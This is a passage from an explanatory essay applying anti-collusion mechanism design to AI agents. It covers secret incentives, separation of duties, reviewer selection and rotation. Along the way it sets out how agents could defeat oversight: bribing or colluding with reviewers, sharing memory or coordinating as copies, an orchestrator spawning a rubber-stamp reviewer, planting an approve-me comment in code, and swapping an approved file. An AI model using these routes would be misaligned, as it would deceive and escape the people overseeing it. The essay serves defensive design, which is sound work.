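Now let the principal draw the wage at random and tell only the reviewer. The worker ends up with 1 − 2 = −1 if the reviewer reports it, and a bribe of *b* saves it 2 − *b* if the reviewer accepts. Writing *P*(*b*) for the chance of acceptance, the worker expects −1 + (2 − *b*)*P*(*b*). The offence doesn't pay as long as *P*(*b*) is at most 1/(2 − *b*) for every *b*. Since a bribe of *b* is enough for any reviewer with a wage below 2*b*, the share of reviewers earning *w* or less can be as high as

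*F*(*w*) = 1/(2 − *w*/2), for *w* from 0 to 2.

The principal spends least by going right up to this limit. Half of the reviewers then get a wage of zero, two thirds get 1 or less, and nobody gets more than 2. The average wage is

∫₀² [1 − *F*(*w*)] d*w* = 2 − 2 ln 2 ≈ 0.61,

which agrees with Ortner and Chassang's general formula. It is less than a third of the known wage, and it deters the worker equally well, because every bribe is either too likely to fail or too expensive.

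A cruder version with two wages, 0 and 2, costs 1 on average. In effect, it hides a few hard-to-corrupt reviewers among the rest. Ortner and Chassang compare it to Operation Ampscam in New York, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them.

The principal can also reward the reviewer for reporting offences. According to the formulas in Ortner and Chassang's appendix, if it pays twice the usual wage for a report, the known wage falls from 2 to 0.67 and the average secret wage falls to about 0.20. An even larger reward would tempt the reviewer to accuse honest workers.

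A company with AI reviewers may find it easier to vary how often it rechecks their approvals than to vary their pay. In the payment-service example, the worker earned 10 points for an accepted change, and the shortcut saved it 5 points of effort. Suppose the reviewer notices every shortcut and loses 10 points if a recheck shows that it hid one. If the worker knows the recheck rate, the company has to recheck half of all approvals to deter the shortcut. If the rates are secret and differ between reviewers, an average of about 15% is enough. Half of the reviewers would face no rechecks and the rest would face rates of up to 50%, but honest reviewers would lose no points even at the highest rate.

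This saving depends on unchecked reviewers being honest unless somebody bribes them. If the checking rate is zero, nothing deters a reviewer from approving work blindly to save effort. The company could also hide who reviews whom. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) analyses confidential random assignment, but leaves collusion out of its model and warns that side payments would make the problem more serious.

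Mistaken findings cause more trouble. If the reviewer sometimes finds evidence against a worker that did its job, that worker has good reason to offer a small bribe, because some reviewers will take it. Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026) point out in *Turning Bribes into Lemons* that this can undo the deterrent, since a worker that expects to escape punishment with a small bribe has less reason to do its job.

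### When an extra secret helps the briber

The calculation above assumes that the wage is the reviewer's only secret. If reviewers also differ in how reluctant they are to lie, and the worker can't see this either, random wages can make bribery easier.

In this example, the penalty is still 2 and the detection rate is still a half, but a reviewer will lie only for a bribe that covers the expected wage loss plus a private amount between 0 and 2. The chance that this amount is below *x* is *x*²/4, so strong reluctance is more common than weak reluctance. With a known wage of 1, the worker's best bribe is 1.5. A quarter of reviewers accept it, so bribery is worth 0.125 to the worker on average.

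Suppose the principal secretly pays half of the reviewers nothing and the other half 2. The worker's best bribe falls to about 1.41, but the acceptance rate rises to 27% and the value of bribery rises to 0.16. About half of the unpaid reviewers accept the bribe, compared with only 4% of the well-paid ones. Most reviewers were already unwilling to take a bribe, so the principal gained little by paying some of them more and lost a lot by paying others less.

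Ortner and Chassang prove that the result depends on the shape of this distribution. If the chance that a reviewer's cost is below *x* rises at an increasing rate as *x* grows, as it does here, a fixed wage is best for any budget. If it rises at a decreasing rate, because most reviewers have few scruples, random wages are best. Random wages also help whenever the worker's best bribe against a fixed wage is at most half the penalty. AI reviewers that developers have trained hard for honesty may resemble the example, and if so, a company should give them all the same incentives.

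A principal can use the reports it receives, even without checking them, to find out whether varying reviewers' pay more widely would reduce offending. Suppose it pays most reviewers 1, a small group 0 and another group of the same size 2. If 10% of the reviewers paid 0 report offences, along with 20% of those paid 1 and 36% of those paid 2, the two small groups average 23%. Because this is more than 20%, moving a few more reviewers from 1 to 0 and 2 in equal numbers will reduce offending. The comparison works because all three groups face workers who behave the same way, but it supports only small changes, since the workers will adjust. Comparing total reports before and after a policy change can't show whether offending has fallen, because a drop in reports could mean fewer offences or more successful bribes.

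### Telling only the reviewer which report pays

Random wages only reduce the cost of deterring bribes. *Sweet Lemons* (von Negenborn and Pollrich, 2020) eliminates that cost by making the worker's pay random as well. It also drops the assumption of hard evidence. The worker and the reviewer both know the truth but can report anything.

As explained earlier, when payments are known, such a pair chooses the report that brings it the most in total. Suppose a repair is either easy or hard, and the worker gains 10 points whenever the company acts on the wrong answer. To get the truth about easy repairs, the company has to pay the pair at least 10 more for "easy" than for "hard". To get the truth about hard repairs, it has to pay at least 10 more for "hard" than for "easy", and no set of known payments can do both.

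The company can instead toss a coin and tell only the reviewer how it landed. If the two reports agree, the company adds these amounts to the agents' ordinary pay:

| Coin | Joint report | Reviewer | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | "Easy" | +5.5 | −11 |
| Heads | "Hard" | −5.5 | +11 |
| Tails | "Easy" | −5.5 | +11 |
| Tails | "Hard" | +5.5 | −11 |

If the reports disagree, both agents receive a large penalty, so neither gains by lying alone. Each amount averages to zero over the two sides of the coin.

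Suppose the repair is easy and the worker wants both itself and the reviewer to call it hard. On heads, the reviewer would lose 11 by lying and the worker would gain 32, with 10 coming from the wrong decision and 22 from pay. On tails, the reviewer would gain 11 and the worker would lose 12.

The reviewer will therefore accept a bribe below 11 only on tails, when the lie hurts the worker. It will accept a bribe above 11 on heads or tails, but the worker gains only 10 on average from the lie. The reviewer could offer to pay the worker on tails, but it would pay at most 11 for a lie that costs the worker 12.

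A deal in which the worker and reviewer lie only on heads also fails. The worker must offer the reviewer a bribe of 11 to lie on heads. On tails, the reviewer could claim that the coin had landed heads, collect that bribe and gain another 11 in pay, so the worker must offer it 22 to admit to tails. The bribes average 16.5, which is more than the worker's average gain of 16.

Economists call this a lemons problem, after George Akerlof's analysis of the used-car market. Sellers of bad cars are the most eager to sell, so a seller's willingness to accept an offer is evidence that the car is bad. Similarly, the reviewer here is most eager to collude when collusion hurts the worker.

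von Negenborn and Pollrich's theorem covers any number of possible findings. Whatever the principal could achieve if it saw the reviewer's information itself, it can also achieve when only the worker and the reviewer see it and can collude, and the reviewer's expected pay is zero. They prove that no side deal can upset honest reporting, though they don't rule out that the agents might settle into some other, dishonest pattern.

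The theorem assumes that both agents care only about their average pay, apart from the worker's interest in the decision. It also assumes that the reviewer can't prove what the principal told it, that the reviewer learns the secret before it can collude, and that side payments can't depend on what the principal later pays. If they could, the worker could promise to cover whatever the reviewer lost by lying and take whatever the reviewer gained. The reviewer would lose nothing by agreeing, and the worker would be 10 points better off on average.

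The penalties can also be very large. If the reviewer can't lose money, the principal has to make its bonus rare and the worker's matching loss larger. If bonuses were available only 1% of the time, the worker's loss in the example would exceed 2,000 points. The principal can reverse the roles if only the worker has limited liability. When neither agent can lose much, von Negenborn and Pollrich think their method probably can't solve the general problem.

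### A hotel, an auditor and two secret cards

Stapenhurst and Clausen's design works when neither agent can lose anything, provided the evidence is hard. In their example, a developer wants permission for a hotel that would earn him £10m. A regulator hires an auditor, who may find proof that the hotel would harm wildlife. She can destroy this proof but can't fabricate it. The regulator could promise her £10.1m for it, which is more than the developer could offer, but would then pay £10.1m each time she found proof.

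The regulator can already reduce the cost by telling only one of them a secret. Suppose it tosses a coin and shows the result only to the auditor. If she reports her evidence, the regulator pays her £5m on heads or pays the developer £10m on tails. She would accept a bribe below £5m only on tails, when the developer would be better off if she reported. A bribe above £5m would leave him with less than the £5m he can expect on average without bribing her. The regulator pays £7.5m on average, plus a little to break ties.

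In the poker version, the regulator deals each of them a secret card, a number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. If the auditor reports her evidence, they show their cards. A player wins £10.1m if its number is at least twice the other's. Each wins a quarter of the time, and half the time nobody wins, so the regulator pays £5.05m on average.

If they hide the evidence, they have £10m to share, about twice what they can expect from a report. Even so, they can't agree to split it equally. Suppose each plans to accept £5m whatever its card. A player with a card of 1 wins half of all showdowns and expects £5.05m from refusing, so it refuses, as does any other player whose card is above 10/10.1, or about 0.99.

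Either player can block the deal, so a player's choice matters only when the other accepts. Each therefore has to work out what it could win against a player who would accept, whose card is now at most 0.99. Against such players, a card of 0.99 wins half the time and is worth £5.05m, so its holder refuses too. The cut-off falls to 0.99², or about 0.98, then to 0.99³, and so on. After 100 rounds of this reasoning it is about 0.37, and it keeps falling towards zero, so no player would accept, whatever its card.

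*Deterring Bribery with Scotch Hold 'em Poker* (Clausen and Stapenhurst, 2023) briefly explains why unequal splits fail as well. Let the auditor's share be *b* and the developer's 1 − *b*, and let *A* and *D* be the highest cards with which the auditor and the developer, respectively, accept. An auditor with card *A* wins with probability *A*/(2*D*) against a developer who accepts, so *b* must be more than *A*/(2*D*). Likewise, 1 − *b* must be more than *D*/(2*A*). Multiplying the two inequalities gives *b*(1 − *b*) > 1/4, which is impossible because the product of two shares that add up to 1 is at most 1/4.

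### How an arbitrator beats a fixed handicap

So far, the players can only accept or refuse a split. An arbitrator that both of them trust can do better. It pays each player £1m to take part and asks for their cards. If one of them would win a showdown, it tells the auditor to report her evidence, and the winner keeps the prize. Otherwise, it tells her to hide the evidence, and the arbitrator keeps the £10m.

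The players have no reason to lie about their cards, because lying could only cause a showdown that nobody wins or prevent one that somebody would have won. The players and the arbitrator together collect a prize every time. Each player expects £3.525m, £1m more than by refusing, and the arbitrator nets £3m.

Stapenhurst and Clausen fix this by making the handicap random. The regulator multiplies a player's number by a random number between 0 and 1 instead of halving it, and nobody sees the random number until the showdown. The average cost is still £5.05m, but the arbitrator can no longer tell in advance who would win. A handicapped player with card *x* beats a lower card *z* with probability 1 − *z*/*x*, so the higher card always has some chance.

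Under the arbitrator's old contract, a player gets nothing more when the auditor hides the evidence but has a chance of £10.1m in a showdown. Every player would therefore claim to have the best possible card. The arbitrator has to pay for honest answers, and Stapenhurst and Clausen prove that this always costs too much. If an arrangement leads the players to hide the evidence with probability *h*, the arbitrator collects £10m × *h* and has to pay out at least £10.1m × *h*.

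They also prove that when there are two players and neither can lose money, no other scheme that blocks every side contract can cost less than half the stake. With more players, the cost falls to 1/*n* of the stake, where *n* is the number of parties who must agree, including the developer.

| Arrangement for a £10m stake | Average payment when there is evidence |
|---|---|
| Reward the auditor for reporting | £10.1m |
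| Coin toss that only the auditor sees | £7.5m |
| Best possible design with one informed player | £6.3m |
| Poker with the developer and one auditor | £5.05m |
| Poker with the developer and three auditors | £2.5m |

The result for several auditors assumes that either all of them have the evidence or none do. Stapenhurst and Clausen leave open what the regulator should pay when only some of them report it. Three AI reviewers with a shared memory would count as one player, since none could keep its incentive secret from the others.

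Poker also rewards the developer, even though his own conduct may have caused the problem. In the software example, a worker caught taking a shortcut would lose its 10 points but win about 2.5 on average. The proper repair would then be worth the effort only if the reviewer catches at least 67% of shortcuts, up from 50% without the prize.

The principal can reduce this effect by tilting the odds against the worker. Suppose protecting the wildlife costs the developer £2m and lowers the chance of damaging evidence from 35% to 10%. He will do it only if he expects no more than about £2m from a showdown, but ordinary poker gives him £2.5m, so he leaves the wildlife unprotected. Tilting the odds towards the auditor makes him willing to protect it and raises the regulator's average payment by only about 1%.

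### Whether AI agents can keep the secret from each other

All three designs let the agents talk, because a reviewer can't prove its recheck rate just by stating it. A reviewer with a low rate will claim a high one to ask for a larger bribe, so the worker has no reason to believe any reviewer that claims a high rate. Ortner and Chassang show that, for this reason, reviewers can't fully reveal their pay through bargaining.

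Secret incentives stop working if one agent can prove to the other what the principal wrote. People can show each other their cards, so Stapenhurst and Clausen suggest giving each player a deck of fakes, so that showing a card proves nothing. A company can do the same by giving each agent realistic fakes of the other messages it might have received. The company should not mark the real message with a cryptographic signature that another agent could check.

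Shared memory is a more serious problem, because an agent that can read another's files or transcript doesn't have to trust what it says. An orchestrator that writes the other agents' prompts is just as dangerous, because it would know both cards without paying for honest answers and could arrange a deal that the random handicap would otherwise prevent. The company therefore has to send each secret directly to the agent concerned and keep it out of any log the others can open.

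Players can also defeat poker by agreeing not to look at their cards. Before the cards are dealt, each player expects £5m from an equal split and £2.525m from an honest report, so both would agree. A language model can hardly avoid reading text in its context window, but it can reach an agreement before the text arrives, so the company should send the secrets before the agents exchange their first message.

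Copies of one model may not need that message. By the argument from copies, each may expect the other to follow the same rule, and both then do best by accepting whatever card they hold. The cards don't make the agreement fail if the agents choose a single rule for all cards instead of responding to the one they hold.

Repeated dealings weaken poker much more than they weaken a plain reward. A player with the best card gains only £0.05m by refusing an equal split. If refusing also ends a profitable arrangement, the player loses £2.475m on each later occasion, so a chance of about 2% that there will be another is enough to make it accept. Stapenhurst and Clausen suggest assigning auditors at random so that the same pair rarely meets again. But when a company uses its agents thousands of times a day, it is hard to keep that chance below 2%.

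A larger prize makes the scheme more robust. With a prize of £12m, the average payment rises to £6m, and the player would need a 50% chance of another occasion. The unravelling is also faster, with the cut-off dropping below 0.1 after 13 rounds of reasoning, compared with 232 for a prize of £10.1m. The larger prize seems worth the extra cost for schemes involving AI agents.

### Whether they want the prize and see the trap

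Secret payments can't influence agents that don't care about them, such as copies that share a goal and want nothing else. A prize that exists only in a prompt may not influence other agents either. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tried to raise the stakes for the sellers by announcing monitoring, but this made little difference.

Training scores are a more promising reward, because they shape behaviour whether or not the model has a preference for high scores. But a small margin gives only a weak training signal. In points, the best card gives an equal chance of 10.1 or nothing, while the split gives a certain 5. The card is better by only 0.05 points on average, and it would take about 10,000 such cards for the standard error to fall to that size. This is another reason to use a larger prize.

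The designs also assume that agents understand what a partner's willingness to deal reveals, but bargaining experiments give reason to doubt this. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of language models haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap, with each side's price limit hidden or revealed. The five models struck deals in 97.5% to 100% of trials under every condition.

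Informed agents regularly misled their partners, who tended to believe them. Yet contrary to economic theory, the uninformed side got the larger share of the gains. Buyers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70% of the gains when only the seller knew both sides' limits.

Every deal in these markets could benefit both sides, unlike in a lemons market, and the point where their price ranges met always suited both, so there was no strong reason for secrecy to prevent agreement. The results still suggest that models may accept an offer without accounting for why the other side is making it. Such a worker could accept a deal that hurts it, and the principal would still get a false report. Training the models for profit made them better at bargaining but less honest. That could help a principal here, since agents that lie to each other more are less able to prove their claims.

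In other experiments, secrecy even helped agents trade. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 95% of the possible gains when they knew only how the others' values ranked, but 64% when they knew the exact values, because they demanded more and trades fell through.

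In two-sided bargaining, the same kind of disclosure led to better agreements for GPT-6 Sol and much worse ones for Grok 4.7. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that even the strongest bargainers miss some possible gains when information is private. But because disclosure affected the two models differently, a principal can't assume that hiding payments will make its own agents bargain worse. To find out, it would have to plant opportunities for them to collude, with and without hiding the payments, and count how many they take.

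### Whether the principal keeps its promises

A principal that has announced random incentives has reasons to cheat. It could tell every reviewer that its recheck rate is low to save on rechecks, or withhold the poker prize once the evidence is out. If the agents expect this, the secret incentives stop working.

Some of the principal's temptation to rig the draw is easy to remove. Ortner and Chassang suggest that the principal fix a total budget before dividing it among the reviewers, so that giving them all low wages saves nothing. von Negenborn and Pollrich adjust the reviewer's basic pay so that every draw costs the principal the same on average.

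Neither remedy guarantees that the principal will pay afterwards. A human auditor could sue for her prize, but an AI reviewer can't, and it may also suspect that the whole scheme is a test.

The company could prove that it dealt the cards fairly, for instance by publishing a sealed record of the draw and opening it later. But a record that proves to the worker which card it got could also prove this to the reviewer. The agents could then make side payments that depend on the cards, and keeping the cards secret would do much less to make their agreements fail.

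Cryptographers have designed electronic voting systems that count votes correctly without giving voters a receipt they could show to a vote buyer. Stapenhurst and Clausen cite these systems and expect a similar method to work for poker without a trusted dealer. Until such a method exists, the dealer should be a simple program that the company controls, because the other agents could bribe an AI dealer.

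Secret recheck rates require less trust than prizes, because the company owes an honest reviewer nothing extra and agents with some record of past cases can see that it rechecks some approvals. But the company should draw new rates for each task. Otherwise, a worker that remembers which reviewers escaped rechecks last time would know which ones to approach.

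## Separating duties and appointing reviewers

Secret payments influence only agents that want them. A principal can also limit what each agent is able to do, so that a bad change needs several agents' help regardless of what the agents want. Accountants call this *separation of duties*, a rule that no single party may carry out all the steps of a sensitive task. A wrongdoer must then find accomplices, and whether it succeeds depends partly on who appoints the other agents and how long they work together.

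### Two keys and a purchase order

Saltzer and Schroeder observed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, so a single mistake, lie or betrayal isn't enough to open it. Their examples are bank deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the right command.

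David Clark and David Wilson applied separation of duty to business records in 1987. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, retells Clark and Wilson's example of a company buying goods. Someone orders the goods, someone checks the invoice against the order, someone checks the delivery against the invoice, and someone authorises the payment. A computer can confirm that the records agree, but not that the goods are in the warehouse. One person who makes all the records can make false ones agree, but if different people make them, a thief who invents a delivery needs others to invent matching entries. A company with AI agents has a similar problem. If an agent writes a fix for a bug that charges customers twice, the company's systems can confirm that the fix has an author, an approval and a passing test, but not that it will stop the double charges.

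The US standards agency NIST lists separation of duties as control AC-5 in its catalogue of security controls. An organisation has to identify the duties that need separating and set access permissions to match. NIST describes the aim as reducing the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", so the control mainly targets people who act alone. NIST also says that staff who administer access should have no control over audits. By the same logic, an orchestrator that gives other agents their permissions shouldn't control the logs.

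Separation of duties differs from *least privilege*, which Saltzer and Schroeder list as a separate principle. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the permissions its job requires. If one agent's job is to write, approve and merge the payment fix, least privilege allows it all three permissions. Separation of duties forbids giving one agent that whole job. It also needs some degree of least privilege to work, because if a company splits the job among three agents but gives each of them full administrator access, any one of them can still do all of it.

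### The smallest group that can do harm

Li and colleagues give the rule a precise form. Let *P* be the set of permissions a task needs and *P*(*a*) the permissions that agent *a* holds. The rule holds for a number *k* if every group *G* with fewer than *k* members lacks at least one of the necessary permissions:

*P* ⊄ ⋃ *P*(*a*), taken over all *a* in *G*

To put a change into the live payment service, agents have to write it, approve it and merge it. How many agents that takes depends on how the company assigns the permissions:

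| Arrangement | Smallest group with every permission |
|---|---|
| One agent writes, approves and merges | 1 |
| Worker writes, reviewer approves, orchestrator merges and may also approve | 2 |
| Worker writes, reviewer approves, orchestrator merges | 3 |
| As above, but a merge needs approval from two reviewers | 4 |

These numbers include every agent that has to take part, even those that don't know anything is wrong. An orchestrator that merges whatever the reviewer approves will unknowingly help release a bad change, so only the worker and the reviewer need to collude. If the reviewer also approves changes without looking at them, the worker needs no accomplice. The smallest group of colluders therefore has *k* members only if every agent checks the change before using its permission.

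Even then, *k* doesn't determine whether the colluders will reach an agreement. In the earlier example, the shortcut saved the worker 5 points of effort. Suppose each reviewer requires 3 points to stay silent. With one reviewer, the worker still gains 2 points from the deal. With two, it would have to give up 6 points, more than it saves, so the deal fails. But if hiding the shortcut were worth 20 points to the worker, it could give both reviewers their 3 points and still gain 14. And reviewers that share the worker's aim, as copies of one model might, would stay silent without receiving any points, however many of them there were.

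A company can apply the rule in two ways. Under *static* separation, it fixes each agent's permissions in advance. Under *dynamic* separation, any agent may do any step, but the system keeps a history of each task and stops an agent that did one step from doing another in the same task.

Static separation can fail when permissions change. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob orders goods, loses his permission to order, and then receives permission to authorise payments. He can then authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. AI agents can change roles much faster than people can. A company might run an agent as a worker in the morning and restart it as a reviewer in the afternoon, while the change it made as a worker is still waiting for approval.

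A history of the task would stop a worker from approving its own change, provided that the system can tell which sessions belong to the same agent. If it treats every new session as a new agent, a worker can approve its own change after a restart. If it treats everything that runs on the same weights as one agent, a company with a single model can't have its agents review each other at all. For routine work, a reasonable compromise is to bar any session that has the worker's notes or memory from reviewing the change. For a payment service, the company might require the reviewer to run on a different model.

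Checking that a static rule holds is easy for a small team but can become very slow for a large one. With 1,000 agents and *k* = 4, there are about 166 million groups of three to check, and raising *k* to 5 multiplies that number by about 250. Li and colleagues prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

Companies therefore usually declare certain roles, such as worker and reviewer, mutually exclusive. A computer can quickly check that agents follow these rules, but following them doesn't ensure that the exclusions achieve their purpose. If the company later lets orchestrators approve urgent fixes, the smallest group drops from three to two, even though no agent has broken a role rule. Li and colleagues show that finding such gaps is also coNP-complete, though it can be converted into a standard logic problem that existing programs often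 solve well in practice.

### What fraud cases show about accomplices

Among people, needing accomplices doesn't stop all fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has studied fraud by employees, managers and owners since 1996. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Range of the middle half of cases |
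|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1,600,000 |

ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get around controls together. That is plausible, but the figures would look similar if large sums attracted more thieves, or if investigators looked harder for accomplices when more money was missing. Rank may also contribute, because senior people may find it easier to recruit others, and the median loss was $475,000 for frauds by owners or executives and $52,000 for those by ordinary employees. The table doesn't adjust for any of these factors. A typical fraud by two people also costs only slightly more per person than a typical fraud by one, at $62,500 against $55,000.

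Each investigator in the sample described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, so small frauds are probably under-represented, and undiscovered frauds are missing. The figures also don't measure how many thefts never happened because a would-be thief couldn't find a partner, though preventing those thefts is the main expected benefit of separating duties. The figures show that collusion is common among the frauds that professionals investigate, but they can't provide a rate for AI agents, which don't risk prison and may already share an interest in the outcome.

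### A gate that agents can't bribe

A principal can assign one of the duties to an ordinary program, which agents can't win over with favours. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a design with four roles. A planner, which can be a language model, proposes an action. A policy gate allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate is a fixed program with 17 rules, and the agent can't modify the gate, its rules or the log.

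The test had 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous action, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rule file. An agent might disguise an action by writing a forbidden file path in an unusual way. Jing assumed that the agent was hostile and counted any request for a person's confirmation as granted, as though the agent could approve it itself. In the results below, "attacks" means the 117 disguised attempts that could run.

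| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full four-role design | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox is an operating-system restriction on which files a program can change. The last large gain in security therefore came from confining the agent, which separation of duties doesn't require. The sandbox also caused the whole loss of usefulness, blocking 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks because it closed some places where the gate permitted work. Jing treats this as a mismatch that better configuration could reduce. With so few tasks, the true rate of blocked tasks could be between about 5% and 22%.

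The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real one, 5 of 66 had an effect, or 7.6%. But these five weren't the attacks the simulation had predicted would work, so the close match is partly luck. One attack deleted a file outside the permitted area because the sandbox didn't block deletions on a different drive. Jing also reports that the final version wrongly allowed 23% of dangerous actions, which matches 17 of the 74 undisguised ones. Some of these were probably requests for confirmation that the test counted as granted.

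Telling models to be careful worked much worse. Jing instructed three models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous and tested them on a smaller sample. Claude Opus 5 let through 90% of the disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 95%, and GPT-6 Astra all of them, though the models also refused almost no ordinary tasks.

Jing's most useful finding for the payment fix is that an approval should cover the exact file that will run. An early version of the system approved a description of an action without checking the file, so an agent could get approval for a harmless file and then run a different one. A worker could use the same trick to get the proper repair approved and then release the shortcut. When the executor checked that the file was identical to the one the gate had approved, the share of approval attacks it blocked rose from 61% to 90%. Jing also had to make each approval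 valid only once, because agents could reuse old ones.

The log lost about 10% of its entries when two programs wrote to it at the same time, and 31% when eight did, until Jing added a lock that made them take turns. Without the lock, a company couldn't tell whether a missing review was an accident or a cover-up.

Jing left collusion between agents out of the study. A gate like this can require that a reviewer has approved the exact file that is about to go live. But its rules cover what an agent may do, and no rule can list every way a repair might be inadequate. A reviewer still has to judge whether the repair is adequate, and the worker can still try to collude with that reviewer.

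### Approving one's own request

Jing quotes an industry analysis in which the security company Kovrr points out that separation of duties works for people because they can't approve their own requests, while agents can, "by routing through each other."

Suppose the orchestrator may merge changes but not approve them. It starts a new agent as the reviewer and tells it to approve anything that passes the tests. The new agent follows its instructions and approves the shortcut. The log shows two agents following the proper steps, but the orchestrator in effect made both decisions, and it didn't need a bribed or dishonest reviewer to do so.

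*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes a principle that would prevent this. Authority should only shrink as it passes from a person to an orchestrator and from the orchestrator to its workers. Under this principle, an orchestrator without permission to approve changes can't create an agent that has it. But the orchestrator may still be able to influence a reviewer that the company appoints, for example by writing the reviewer's prompt or choosing which files the reviewer sees. The worker can also influence the reviewer by leaving a comment in the code that tells the reviewer to approve it.

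Counting accounts overstates how many independent decisions went into a change. If the orchestrator writes the prompts for both the worker and the reviewer, the three accounts may be a single party, making *k* effectively 1.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such connections before the agents start work. It links two agents if their permissions reach far enough across the organisation and either they can message each other or one can write to something the other reads. Any group of linked agents is a possible coalition.

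The method measures that reach on a tree of the company's departments and systems. The distance between two permissions is 2^−(2*D* + 1), where *D* is how many levels below the top the smallest unit containing both sits. The method multiplies this distance by a factor from 1 to 2 for sensitive material. A permission in finance and one in engineering are at least 0.5 apart, because the smallest unit containing both is the whole company. Two permissions within a single program three levels down are at most about 0.016 apart.

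A company with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore find a worker on the payment code that can message the agent reconciling customers' accounts. Together, they could release a bad repair and hide the double charges. But the company would miss a worker and a reviewer whose permissions cover only the payment program, even though the reviewer reads everything the worker writes. Parisel leaves such local connections to ordinary access controls. The method is more useful for finding accomplices that a company hasn't thought of than for deciding whether to trust an obvious pair, such as a worker and its reviewer.

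### Who picks, pays and keeps the reviewer

The best evidence on how to appoint reviewers comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to have their emissions measured by a private auditor, whom they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed this for 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random fifth of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

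Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, tiny airborne particles such as soot. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

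Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more honestly when the factory hadn't hired them. This suggests the terms of the job mattered more than the auditor's character. The experiment can't show which terms mattered most, because random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements were introduced together.

An orchestrator that chooses its own reviewers is in the factory's position. It may not pay them, but its ratings could feed into their training scores, and it can decide which ones to use again. This can corrupt reviews even if no agent intends it. Suppose half of the reviewers are strict and reject 30% of changes, while the other half are lenient and reject 10%. The orchestrator keeps a reviewer until it rejects something, then picks another at random, perhaps only because rejections slow the work down. A strict reviewer lasts 3.3 changes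 on average and a lenient one 10, so lenient reviewers end up doing 75% of the reviews.

The company should draw reviewers at random from its own list, score their reviews against its own rechecks, and not let the orchestrator dismiss them. It should also write the reviewers' instructions, because otherwise the orchestrator could still tell them what to overlook, even if it can't choose them.

Rejections need to stay on record as well. Suppose an honest reviewer misses the shortcut 20% of the time. If the orchestrator can keep submitting the same change to new reviewers, it has a 67% chance of getting an approval within five attempts. Random assignment doesn't help here, because each new reviewer might also miss the shortcut. After a rejection, the company should accept a new review only if the worker has changed the code, and it should tell the new reviewer what the last one found.

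A company can test these rules more easily than the researchers in Gujarat could. It could let orchestrators choose the reviewers for some tasks and assign them at random for others, independently vary who scores the reviewers, and recheck a sample from every group. This would take perhaps a few hundred rechecks and would show which part of the Gujarat reform helps with the company's own agents.

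### Why pairs should not stay together

Even an independently appointed reviewer may collude with a worker it meets every day. Tirole pointed out that long relationships help a coalition enforce its agreements.

Abbink (2004) tested staff rotation as a remedy in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-corruption Policy*, a laboratory experiment prompted by new German rules on moving officials between posts. A player in the role of a firm could send money to a player in the role of an official. The official could accept or refuse the money, and then made a decision that could favour the firm but cost everyone else more than the firm gained. An official who took the money could still decide against the firm. In one version of the game the same pairs played together for 30 rounds, while in the other Abbink formed new pairs every round.

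Changing partners reduced the average bribe by almost half and the number of harmful decisions by about two thirds. It didn't eliminate either, because some officials returned a favour even to a firm they would probably not meet again. Language models learn from human writing, so they may return such favours too.

In the earlier example of a side contract without a court, a worker kept its promise to a reviewer only if it expected at least a 77% chance, after each task, of meeting that reviewer again, or about 3.3 further tasks together. If the company draws the reviewer at random from a pool of ten, the worker needs to expect ten times as many further tasks, or about 33, for the promise to be worth keeping. With a pool of 100, it needs to expect about 333.

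So a large pool is enough for workers that do a few jobs and then shut down, but not for one that handles thousands of changes, because it will meet every reviewer many times. The calculation also assumes that only the cheated reviewer retaliates. If reviewers can warn each other about a worker that breaks its promises, they can all punish it, and random matching has little effect. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise the mechanisms that users share, because each one is a possible channel between them. A shared memory or message board would give reviewers such a channel.

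Companies can prevent reviewers and workers from trading favours by starting a new reviewer for each change and deleting its memory afterwards. The reviewer then has no record of past favours to return and won't exist later to receive a reward. Few human organisations could replace an inspector after every inspection, but for AI agents this is often the default. The main drawback is that each new reviewer has to learn the code from scratch and doesn't know which workers have taken shortcuts before. The company can supply that history from its own records, so reviewers don't have to pass anything on to each other.

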